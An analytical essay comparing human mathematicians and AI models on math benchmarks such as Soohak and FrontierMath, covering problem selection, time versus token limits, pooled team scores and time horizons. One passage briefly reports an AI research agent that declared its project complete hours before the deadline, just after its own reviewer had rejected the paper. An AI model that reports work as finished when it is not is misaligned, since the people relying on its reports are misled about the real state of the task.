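Contest success and research ability are different. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* is by a mathematician who missed the US olympiad team after a nine-hour, six-question exam and still became a tenured professor.

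The selection of problems may matter as much as the format. Son and colleagues had GPT-5 label every problem in the collection by type. If the 79 test problems had the same mix as the sets they apparently came from, the test looked roughly like this:

| | Olympiad style | Undergraduate | Graduate or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 calibration problems | 28 | 15 | 6 |
| 30 Challenge problems | 7 | 6 | 17 |
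| All 79 | 35 | 21 | 23 |

A doctorate would have been a particular advantage on perhaps 23 of the 79 problems, an estimate based on a language model's coarse labels. A team could have scored about 70% without solving any of those 23, far more than any team did score.

Many of the easier problems also closely resembled ones that olympiad contestants train on. Contributors to Soohak-Mini often took an existing contest problem, such as one from the IMO shortlist (the pool of candidate problems for the olympiad), kept its central trick and changed the numbers or the setting. Five students submitted 434 questions in total, most of which ended up at the collection's easiest level. A former olympiad medallist would recognise some of these tricks at once, while a researcher who had never trained for contests, or had done so long ago, would have to work them out.

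The topics also support this explanation. Number theory, combinatorics and geometry, all olympiad subjects, account for 495 of the 1,141 problems in the whole collection.

Time pressure would have added to this advantage. A team that worked through the set together would have had less than three and a half minutes per problem. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* makes a similar point about school competitions, where the time limits are hard on people and success depends on quickly recognising the right approach. Researchers have little reason to practise that, because they can usually spend a week finding out that an approach is wrong.

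The breadth of the Challenge set worked against the researchers, who might otherwise have been expected to do better there. Nova-Math's call for problems, *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, describes a Challenge problem as one that typically only a few experts in related areas can solve. Five researchers cover only a few such areas between them, so thirty problems spread across mathematics might include two or three that suit them, or none.

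The mismatch explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the researchers should have done better, relative to the students, on the graduate-level problems than on the olympiad ones, and they should catch up when everyone has more time. Breaking down the team scores by problem type would test the first prediction without another session.

### One team of each kind

Son and colleagues also make the stronger claim that contest training rather than research experience "drives performance" on the test. Five teams cannot establish that, because with only one team per background, nobody can separate the effect of the background from the effect of the particular five people on the team.

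The student teams' scores did not follow their olympiad records. Team C had a better record than team B but scored lower. Team A's members had won nine IMO awards, counting honourable mentions, yet the team finished below both. Son and colleagues suggest that team A did worse because its members had studied computer science instead of mathematics. That is reasonable, but with only five teams and an extra explanation allowed for any team that doesn't fit the pattern, almost any ranking could be explained.

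The gap between teams B and C is small enough to be luck. The scores would be the strongest evidence that team B was better if it solved every problem team C solved and five more. Even then, if the teams were equally good and each of those five problems was equally likely to be solved by either team, one team would win all five about one time in 16. The researchers finished at least six problems behind team B, but possibly only one behind team C.

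Similar teams can also score very differently. In the FrontierMath competition, where most teams had a similar mix of students and experts, scores generally ranged from three to six problems. A second team of researchers on Soohak might have beaten team C or come last.

Team E was also probably not typical of research mathematicians. Its PhDs were in mathematics and computer science, and not every member had published mathematical research. Son and colleagues list no contest results for the team, perhaps because its members had none or because their degrees seemed more relevant.

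Motivation is harder to assess. Everyone received the same $340, and the paper mentions no prizes. If Daniel Litt is right that professionals lack the motivation of a contest, that probably applies here, since students who have spent years in competitions may enjoy an afternoon like this more than researchers do. There is no measure of effort to test this idea, though the impression that shared rooms raised engagement suggests that effort varied.

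Adding more teams would have cost little. The 25 participants cost $340 each, or $8,500 in total, which is less than the project's advertised price for three Challenge problems. The schedule was probably the bigger obstacle, since Son and colleagues had four months for everything from contracts and recruitment to the human test.

### Do answer-only problems reward the wrong skills?

Even with a longer session and more researchers, the test would still give credit only for final answers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that final-answer problems usually require different skills from proof problems and from mathematicians' work.

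Its main example is the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number and contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem. The post argues that the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly before time runs out. The writer, an IMO silver medallist who had helped choose problems for contests of this type, found that creative problems with numerical answers were surprisingly hard to make, although in theory such problems could demand as much creativity as a proof.

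The post supports this with a discrepancy in the results of OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could use Python. Yet the writer could not get the public version to solve any recent IMO problem, and on a Hungarian school competition it did somewhat worse than the writer had in ninth grade. One of the problems it failed was to determine whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of each possible length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in eighth and ninth grade had solved it that December.

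Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, had also been surprised. When OpenAI announced a 25% score for the larger model o3, he expected it to win an IMO gold medal easily. He replied to the post that OpenAI had let o3-mini reason for far longer than public users could. He had read the model's long reasoning records from the high-scoring run and found it fairly good at catching its own errors and starting again.

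This reply answers much of the evidence, because the system that scored 32% was not the one that failed on school problems, but it doesn't address the argument about skills. The writer accepted the correction but still thought many of the post's points stood.

Later results leave little doubt that the leading AI systems can now write proofs, whatever skills FrontierMath rewards. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, which requires proofs. In October 2026, thirty experts graded written solutions to ten research problems for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. The best system solved nine.

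Soohak gives people no credit for a good argument if the final answer is wrong. Son and colleagues, who call this format nearly exhausted, write that whole-number answers favour fields where such answers arise naturally, and that proofs, constructions or counterexamples would suit much of higher mathematics better. A researcher from one of the neglected fields would have found few familiar problems in the test, however long it lasted.

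Answer-only problems also differ in how easy they are to guess. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath said that its problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. That contributor had considered it critical to make problems hard to guess, while Litt, who also wrote problems, had not fully absorbed this requirement. Contest training probably also helps with guessing, since experienced contestants are used to working out small cases and spotting a pattern.

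### Choosing problems that models fail

Most Soohak problems were selected because AI models failed to solve them, which also complicates comparisons between people and AI.

Contributors submitted their problems through an online system, and a panel of models tried each one. A problem could enter the Challenge set by this route only if every large open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on the panel failed it. The panel included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. For Soohak-Mini, only small or medium-sized open models had to fail the problem. Nova-Math offered $3,623 for a Challenge problem and $326 for one at the next level down, which gave contributors a strong incentive to write harder problems.

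Such a filter lowers model scores relative to human ones. Suppose that there are 100 candidate problems. An older model can solve 40 of them, and so can a human team, but only 20 are the same. A newer model can solve 60, including 38 of the older model's 40. The organisers now throw out the 40 that the older model solved:

| | All 100 candidates | The 60 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 0% |
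| Newer model | 60% | 37% |
| Human team | 40% | 33% |

The older model matched the team before filtering but now appears far weaker. The newer model's lead over the team has shrunk from 20 points to about 3, although their abilities haven't changed. The filter lowers the newer model's score more than the team's because the newer model solves more of the same problems as the older one. Real models also seem to solve similar sets of problems. For example, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems from the FrontierMath competition.

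Gemini-3-Pro was not on the panel of open models, so it was in the same position as the newer model. Its lead of eight problems over the five teams combined might therefore have been larger on an unfiltered set.

But Son and colleagues bought a third of the Challenge set, 112 problems, from ScienceBench, an online collection of PhD-level exercises. At least one model had already solved each of these problems, so this selection favours models. If the human test drew evenly on the Challenge set, about 10 of its 30 Challenge problems came from ScienceBench.

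A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. With more reasoning and a higher token limit, gpt-oss-120B later solved 101 of the 340 Challenge problems at least once in three attempts. Unless all 101 were among the 112 purchased problems, it solved some that it had failed before they were accepted. Zibrowius (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, describes a similar pattern for 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. One attempt by each of five models left 41 questions unsolved. After 20 runs by each of three of those models, 16 remained, and after three runs by each of two models with heavier reasoning, only 2 remained.

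The filter probably made the problems harder for people too. Contributors told Son and colleagues that it was much easier to stump the models with mathematics that was missing from accessible papers, scattered across obscure sources or behind paywalls. A human team with web access and one afternoon would struggle with such material unless a member knew the area. The filter also tends to collect faulty problems, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Son and colleagues checked disputed answers with the contributors and estimate that at most 5% of the collection has a serious error. At that rate, the human test would have contained up to four faulty problems, nearly as many as separated team B from team C.

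## How does the time allowed change the comparison?

A longer session would probably have raised the human scores in both team tests, but nobody has measured by how much. On machine-learning and programming tasks, people have gained more from extra time than AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps using tools) have. There is less evidence from mathematics, and most of it concerns how long problems take people and models rather than how their scores change with more time.

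### Time per problem

The FrontierMath competition and the Soohak test both allowed 4.5 hours, so a team of five had 22.5 person-hours. The number of problems was very different:

| | FrontierMath competition | Soohak test |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 23 | 79 |
| Minutes per problem if the team works together | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Person-minutes per problem if members work separately | 59 | 17 |
| Person-hours per correct answer | 5.1 (average team) | 0.75 (best team) |

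Teams could skip problems and spend more time on others. Soohak's best team attempted only 38 of the 79 problems, which gave it about 36 person-minutes for each. That is close to the 40 minutes that Epoch AI's participants reported for their favourite problem. But participants probably chose a favourite that went well, so the other problems may have needed more time.

The model o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each FrontierMath problem, while a human team that divided up the problems had three to twelve times as long for each one. Including time spent on failures, the model took 23 to 92 minutes per correct answer, compared with about five person-hours for the average team.

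A short session also caps the human score. Suppose every FrontierMath problem takes the right specialist four hours, at the low end of the "hours or days" in the launch announcement. Each person can then finish only one problem, so a team of five can't solve more than five of the 23 (22%), even if every member is an expert in the right field. The best teams solved six, so some of the problems must have taken less than four hours. Still, this kind of cap may partly explain the low scores. It doesn't apply to the model, because 23 copies can work on the 23 problems at once.

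### Why hours don't convert into tokens or money

People had a time limit and models had a token limit. Son and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable, and there is no common unit for giving people and models equal resources.

A model's working time depends on the hardware and on the company that runs it. For this reason, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gives no exact times for agents. It reports only that they are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Token counts don't depend on the hardware, but companies count tokens in different ways, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

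Money is not a common unit for this comparison because the price of a person-hour varies. Epoch AI's guaranteed payment of $150 comes to $33 an hour, and Soohak's $340 comes to $76. METR (2026) values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour. At those rates, the same afternoon's work by a team of five costs $750, $1,700 or $3,375.

Token limits can lower models' scores just as time limits lower people's. Son and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per problem by default. With five times as many, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B solved 22% of Soohak's Challenge problems at least once in three attempts, up from 15%.

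The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same effect on other benchmarks in *More compute, more capability*. Scores on software tasks rose by about 25% when the token limit went from 1 million to 10 million, and scores on mathematical and academic questions rose by about 22% with a limit of up to 5 million. On a healthcare benchmark, however, scores stopped rising within the usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

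Giving mathematicians a week without raising the models' token limit would also skew the comparison. A fair comparison needs scores for mathematicians at several time limits and for models at several token limits.

### Who gains more from extra time?

Epoch AI's view that people would gain from more time rests partly on earlier results on machine-learning tasks. In RE-Bench, an influential set of AI research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in November 2024, agents did better than people under short time limits but worse under long ones. METR notes the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, and in July 2026 thought it still described agents well.

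METR measured the pattern in dollars on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than a person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. The horizon was $2,300 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

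The exact crossing point is very uncertain. If a 1% speedup costs only $1,000 of human work, the two horizons shrink to $160 and $120. If it costs $10,000, they grow to $9,400 and $14,400. But the agents' curves flatten in every case. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement and running out of them, so doubling an agent's budget doesn't double its gains. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues more broadly that agents generally either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, and that there are relatively few tasks they can do only at a higher cost.

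Studies of AI agents doing research have also found little benefit from long runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains on AI research tasks typically stopped after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining time on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared 135 submissions by nine agents and found no evidence that longer runs produced better work, partly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Comparing runs by the same agent didn't show a benefit either.

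Agents may fall behind people at high budgets partly because they stop early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two runs that ended with less than half of the model-use budget spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Better prompting might fix that, but METR's agents received prompts to continue and still fell behind people at high budgets.

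The most direct recent comparison of people and agents over time comes from programming. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used contests that last 10 to 14 days and have no perfect solution, only better and worse scores. Solutions were rated with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning.

Elo gives a useful standard for judging whether an agent learns from its earlier attempts. If a model makes eleven independent attempts at a task, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten beats the last with odds of 10 to 1, which correspond to a 400-point Elo difference. Repeated attempts without learning therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in the budget.

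When Liu and colleagues pooled the results from 14 problems, several agents at first gained more by continuing than they would have by restarting, but all eventually slowed to the point where starting again from scratch would have been a better use of tokens. The top human contestants gained more from each doubling of their time than from the one before. In the one contest where Liu and colleagues rated people and agents on the same time scale, the agents levelled off within runs of up to three days, while the top ten contestants kept improving and overtook them.

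Part of this contrast may come from how Liu and colleagues chose the people. They looked at contestants who finished in the top 10 or top 50, which favours people who improved late, because those who started well and then got stuck would be less likely to finish that high. The agents' runs had no such selection. An average contestant's curve might look less impressive, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain how the best contestants kept improving for days.

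Researchers do not seem to have compared the scores of mathematicians and models on the same research-level problems at several time limits. Results from other fields may not carry over to mathematics. In a programming contest, people get a score after each submission and can see whether a change helped. Someone halfway through a problem in algebraic geometry usually has no such signal. Contest solutions can also keep improving, while a mathematics problem is finished once somebody has the answer.

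Mathematicians may gain more from long sessions than programmers do. A few more hours wouldn't have filled the gaps in the FrontierMath teams' expertise, but a week might be enough for a good mathematician to learn the theory behind one problem. Models also gain from more attempts, as GPT-5 did in its repeated runs on FrontierMath. With more time, both scores would most likely rise, and the human score would keep rising for longer, but this is an extrapolation.

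### Gowers's hypothesis

In September 2025 Timothy Gowers proposed a reason to expect machines to fall behind on harder mathematics. He was one of the Fields medallists who had looked at FrontierMath problems before the benchmark's launch. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) describes his idea and tests a version of it.

Gowers compared finding a proof to a search. If the shortest good proof has length n, a trained mathematician needs an expected time f(n) to find it and an AI system needs g(n). He hypothesized that g grows much faster than f. If so, an AI system could be far faster than any person on easy problems but slower on hard ones.

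The hypothesis doesn't say what f and g look like. Holmes and Schmitt use a power law:

t_machine = a × t_human^b

The constant a is small because machines carry out individual steps quickly. The exponent b describes how machine time grows as problems get harder, and the hypothesis predicts that it is greater than 1. If b is 2 and a is 1/1,000, with both times in minutes, a problem that takes a person an hour takes the machine less than four minutes. The two are equally fast on a problem that takes about 17 hours, and a problem that takes a person 100 hours takes the machine 600 hours.

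Holmes and Schmitt motivate the formula with a toy model. If a proof is a string of N symbols from an alphabet of A symbols, a blind search checks about A^N strings. A good searcher can rule out most of them, as if the proof were only a fraction p of its length, so the search takes about A^(pN) steps. The exponent b is then the machine's p divided by the human's p. If people can make bigger intuitive jumps, their p is smaller than the machine's and b is greater than 1.

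### The test on Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of computational mathematics problems with numerical answers. It publishes how soon after a problem's release the fastest users solved it. Holmes and Schmitt combined these times for 50 problems released between May 2025 and April 2026 with 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside an agent program that lets it retry or break the problem into parts.

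Human time is the geometric mean of the five fastest solves. Slower times are less reliable because the clock starts at publication, and a user might not open the problem until days later. Machine time is the total number of tokens from all of a model's attempts at a problem, divided by the number of successes. A model that makes four attempts of 50,000 tokens each and succeeds twice uses 100,000 tokens per success. Counting failures matters because the median failure used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success.

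The result was the opposite of the prediction. Of the 25 configurations with usable data, 20 had an exponent below 1, including the strongest models:

| Model | b | 90% interval for b | Increase in tokens when human time rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.813 | 0.61 to 1.03 | 6.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.722 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 5.3 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.644 | 0.49 to 0.80 | 4.4 times |
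| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 2.9 times |

When a problem takes the fastest people ten times as long, GPT-5.4 uses only 4.4 times as many tokens (10^0.644 = 4.4), so its efficiency relative to theirs improves as problems get harder.

AISI found a similar pattern on cybersecurity and software tasks, where the fewest tokens that any agent needed grew with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. However, AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. That is at least a hundredfold increase for sixty times the human time, which implies an exponent above 1. These figures are probably too rough to show whether the exponent is above or below 1.

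All five configurations with b above 1 were agents. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that agent programs may do more explicit searching, which would make them behave more as Gowers predicted. Each of these agents' fits uses only 4 to 17 problems, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Why b might be too low

Holmes and Schmitt calculated b only from problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts. This filter removes the problems the model struggled with most, which matter most for Gowers's hypothesis. When they varied the threshold to check its effect, b for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.51 at 75% to 0.75 at 25%, as harder problems were included, but stayed below 1. No threshold can include a problem that the model never solves, because its cost per success is infinite.

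A fixed overhead on every problem would also lower b. Reasoning models often spend tokens double-checking answers to easy questions. Suppose one problem needs 10,000 tokens and another, which takes people ten times as long, needs 100,000, so the true exponent is 1. If the model wastes another 20,000 tokens on each, the totals become 30,000 and 120,000, and the exponent appears to be 0.6. That is close to GPT-5.4's result, although nobody knows how large the overhead on Project Euler is.

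Project Euler problems also involve a lot of programming. Holmes and Schmitt give the example of a person who thinks for 30 minutes and then codes for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and codes for 15. The model takes 60 minutes and the person takes 150, even though the model is slower at the mathematics. If harder problems need more coding, b could fall below 1 without the model being any better at finding ideas. Coding also helps with FrontierMath problems, so the result may apply better to them than to proofs.

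The human baseline uses the times of the five fastest solvers among everyone who tried each problem. These are different people on each problem, so the baseline resembles a best-of-many score more than the time of any one mathematician. Using the fastest 50 instead lowers GPT-5.4's b to 0.47, so a broader sample doesn't support Gowers's hypothesis either.

Some of the fastest people may have used AI. If so, it probably shortened their times most on easier problems, because models can solve those. The gap between easy and hard problems would then look larger for people than it is, which would make b too low. Timing a fixed group of people under supervision would avoid this, but research mathematics mostly lacks human baselines of that kind.

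Even with these doubts, the study is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. On problems that models can usually solve, the models' costs don't seem to grow faster than human time. The hypothesis could still be right about problems they usually can't solve.

### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises how a model's success rate falls as problems take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human solving time at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not describe how long the model itself works. METR introduced the measure for software tasks, and Holmes and Schmitt applied it to Project Euler with the same formula:

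success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a problem, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

GPT-5.4 had the longest horizon, at 4.3 hours, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.4 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.6 hours. A year earlier, in March 2025, the longest was about five minutes, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A line through the seven models that each set a new record implies that the horizon doubled about every 75 days.

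These numbers depend heavily on the human baseline. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours if human time means the fastest solve, and 107 hours if it means the average of the fastest 50. Much of that increase comes from people who started late, so 107 hours is certainly too high as a measure of working time. But 4.3 hours is probably too low for a typical strong mathematician, since only a few people solved each problem that fast.

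On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper, so a doubling time depends partly on the token limit the testers chose.

Holmes and Schmitt also tried a simpler formula, in which a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour of human time. The success rate then halves at regular intervals, about every 4.1 hours for GPT-5.4. Both formulas fit the data reasonably well, but they make very different predictions for long problems:

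| Human solving time | GPT-5.4's success rate, time-horizon formula | GPT-5.4's success rate, constant-risk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 52% | 51% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

On a problem that takes a week of human work, the model would need about 16 attempts per success according to one formula and about 900 according to the other. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the best models' horizons, which is too few to tell which formula is more accurate.

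This matters for Gowers's hypothesis. If the constant-risk formula held for long problems, the number of attempts per success would grow exponentially with human time, and the cost would eventually exceed any power law. Machines would then fall behind on hard problems because they make too many mistakes, even though each successful attempt would cost little. This could happen even if the exponent is below 1 on the problems that a model usually solves.

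### Contest mathematics

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) also estimates time horizons for contest mathematics, science questions and programming. These horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. On practice versions of the AIME, the doubling time was about three months.

Horizons that long are possible in a contest that allows an average of 12 minutes per question because METR adjusted human times for failure. It counted the total time people would spend if they tried a question one after another until somebody solved it. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which puts the longest at about 24 minutes. It also assumed that only one in ten good contestants solves the last question, so that question could count as four hours even though nobody works on it for that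 long.

The same convention would change how the FrontierMath results look. The average team spent 59 person-minutes per problem and solved about one in five, which gives the figure of roughly five person-hours per correct answer. A model that solves such problems half the time could have a "five-hour horizon" even if each successful person needed only an hour.

METR's human times for contests are also mostly guesses. The AIME times came from an estimate of how contestants should divide the contest's three hours. For the MATH benchmark, one of METR's researchers timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. METR listed FrontierMath among the benchmarks that still needed human timing data.

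### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) argues that the time a task takes a person is a critical measure of its difficulty. Research mathematics is among the slowest things people do, and a mathematician may work on a problem on and off for decades without knowing whether the approach is right. Williamson expects AI systems to keep improving at mathematics, because METR's time horizons have grown exponentially and nobody has a good theory of what models will be able to do.

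Human solving time has an advantage over a percentage score because it has no upper limit and means roughly the same thing on different benchmarks. It also fits the Project Euler data, where models failed more often on problems that took people longer. But, as Daniel Litt objects, solving time depends on who is solving the problem and how motivated they are.

The time horizon is hardest to use for the problems Williamson has in mind. Nobody records the hours that mathematicians spend on an open problem, and a problem may stay open for decades because few people have tried the right approach. AI systems have since solved some of these problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, but this does not mean that their time horizon is now decades.

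One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) considers whether AI might be limited to proofs that a solver could reach with a short series of hints. The contributor thinks this limit could last only if AI explores possible hints much less efficiently than people do, which is close to Gowers's hypothesis. The contributor bets that AI will soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Even if the limit did last, people would struggle to compete, because they also find proofs that need a long series of hints very difficult.

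METR's measurements don't extend to research on that scale. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A benchmark also can't reach longer times just by adding problems. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. By that standard, all of FrontierMath's problems together count as a task no longer than the longest problem.

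## How should the results of several teams be combined?

The best method depends on what the human score is for. An average shows how a typical team does, while a combined score shows how many problems at least one team solved. In the 2025 FrontierMath competition, o4-mini scored 22%, which was above the team average of 19% but below the combined score of 35%. However, the model had one attempt at each problem, while the eight teams had up to eight between them. With equal attempts, whether one or eight, the model and the humans would probably score about the same.

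### Why pooling favours people

Adding a team to the pool can raise the combined score but never lower it, because wrong answers don't count against the pool. A model that matches the average team's score will therefore score lower than the pool if the pool is large and varied enough.

Epoch AI compares the combined score to pass@8, but only for problems where every team had the relevant expertise. If only two of the eight teams had a topologist, a hard topology problem got at most two serious attempts. Pooling the teams' results also combines different people's knowledge, which repeated runs of one model can't do. This makes up for gaps in each team's expertise, but pooling also gives people extra attempts at problems where they had no such gap.

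Epoch AI's compromise of 20–30% for the competition problems corresponds to five to seven of the 23. The best teams solved six, so this range is close to the better teams' scores. It seems a reasonable proxy for the score of a well-staffed team, although the best of eight scores is usually partly due to luck. The model's five correct answers are also within the range.

### What independent teams would have scored

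Suppose that each team had a 19% chance of solving every problem, independently of the other teams. All eight would miss a given problem with probability 0.81⁸, or about 0.19, so the combined score would be:

1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 81%

That is about 19 of the 23 problems. The teams actually solved eight.

The calculation fails because it treats all problems as equally hard. If every team solves the same half of a test's problems and no team solves the rest, the average and combined scores are both 50%, however many teams take part. For eight teams, the calculation would give a combined score of more than 99%.

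Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general result for repeated attempts by AI models. If the average chance of solving a problem is s, the share of problems solved at least once in n attempts is at most 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The share reaches this limit only if every problem has the same chance of being solved, and it falls further below the limit the more the problems differ in difficulty. The same reasoning applies to teams.

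The competition teams' 35 or so correct answers all fell on the same eight problems, but the totals don't show how evenly they were spread. In the most even case, four or five teams solved every one of the eight. In the most uneven case, all eight teams solved three of the problems, seven teams solved a fourth, and one team solved each of the other four. The expected combined score for a smaller number of teams, picked at random from the eight, differs between these cases:

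| Teams pooled | Most even spread | Most uneven spread | Independent teams, equally hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 29% | 22% | 34% |
| 4 | 34% | 26% | 57% |
| 8 | 35% | 35% | 81% |

In either case, pooling just two teams would on average have been enough to match or beat o4-mini's 22%.

With the even spread, four teams would already have found nearly everything that eight did, so a similar ninth team would add almost nothing. With the uneven spread, each of the last few teams added about half a problem, and a ninth might have done the same. The actual spread was probably somewhere in between. In either case, a team with different expertise could add more, since some of the 15 unsolved problems may have needed a specialist whom no team had.

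The teams on Soohak also tended to solve the same problems. The two best teams scored 38% and 32%, so together they would have reached 58% if their successes had been independent. Son and colleagues report that all five teams together reached 51%.

Overlap also limits how much extra teams improve the average as a measurement. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey sampling, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of strangers:

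effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. It is 0 if teams succeed independently and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For the FrontierMath teams, ρ is about 0.4 with the even spread and 0.8 with the uneven one. Eight attempts at one problem then give only as precise an estimate of the average score on problems of this kind as one or two attempts at different problems. Bay and Yearick find correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3 models on two easier mathematics benchmarks, so the correlation seems to be similar for teams and models.

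An organiser who wants only an average would do better to give each team different problems. Eight teams with 23 problems each could cover 184 problems. But the teams would no longer be directly comparable, and nobody could calculate a combined score.

### How repeated attempts raise a model's score

Epoch AI's October 2025 study of repeated attempts at FrontierMath covers 32 runs of GPT-5 and 16 of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. Newer models have replaced both, but the growth of their scores is useful for comparison with the teams:

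| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

GPT-5 solved 43% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but it would have solved 94% if all the problems had been equally hard for it.

Epoch AI wanted to know whether enough attempts would solve every problem. Some earlier results suggested that each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of problems solved, which would eventually bring any model to 100%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an influential study of repeated sampling, reports more cautiously that a type of curve called an exponentiated power law often, but not always, describes the growth well.

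*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts follows a power law when a benchmark has many problems with a small but real chance of success. The share shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how common the very hard problems are. If that held exactly, each doubling of the number of attempts would solve the same fraction of the problems still unsolved. For GPT-5, the first doubling solved about 8% of them and the last only 3%. This suggests that GPT-5 had almost no chance on many of the remaining problems.

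Epoch AI extrapolated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50% with repeated attempts. As a check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems chosen at random from those no model had solved. GPT-5 solved none of them. This rules out the possibility that many of the unsolved problems need only a few more attempts, but GPT-5 could still have a very small chance of solving them. For example, if a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

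Pooling different models helped more than running GPT-5 repeatedly. All of Epoch AI's runs, across many models, solved 57% of the problems at least once. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably because it was the only system with web search. The 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one such problem. Similarly, a human team with a topologist may solve problems that teams without one cannot.

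Going from one team to eight multiplied the human score by 1.8, while going from one attempt to eight multiplied GPT-5's score by about 1.5 and ChatGPT Agent's by about 1.6. People may have gained more because the teams had different expertise. But the teams also started from a lower score, which left more room to improve, and their gain amounts to fewer than four problems.

### Pairing people and models fairly

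These growth rates allow a rough estimate of what o4-mini would have scored in eight attempts at the competition problems. If its score had grown as much as those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent did, it would have reached 32% to 36%, or seven or eight problems:

| Comparison | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One team and one attempt | 19% | 22% |
| Eight teams and one attempt | 35% | 22% |
| Eight teams and eight attempts | 35% | about 32–36% (estimated) |

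Only the uneven pairing gives a clear winner. The estimate uses growth rates from other models and a different set of problems, so it is too rough to identify the winner when the gap is only one or two problems. But it suggests that most of the teams' 13-point lead came from having more attempts.

The Soohak comparison was uneven in the same way, but Gemini-3-Pro still won by 61% to 51%. On the full problem sets, Son and colleagues found that counting the best of three attempts raised its score from 30% to 44% on the Challenge set and from 72% to 81% on Soohak-Mini. For the human test's mix of problems, the gain is about 11 points, so three attempts would probably have raised Gemini-3-Pro's score on that test to around 70%.

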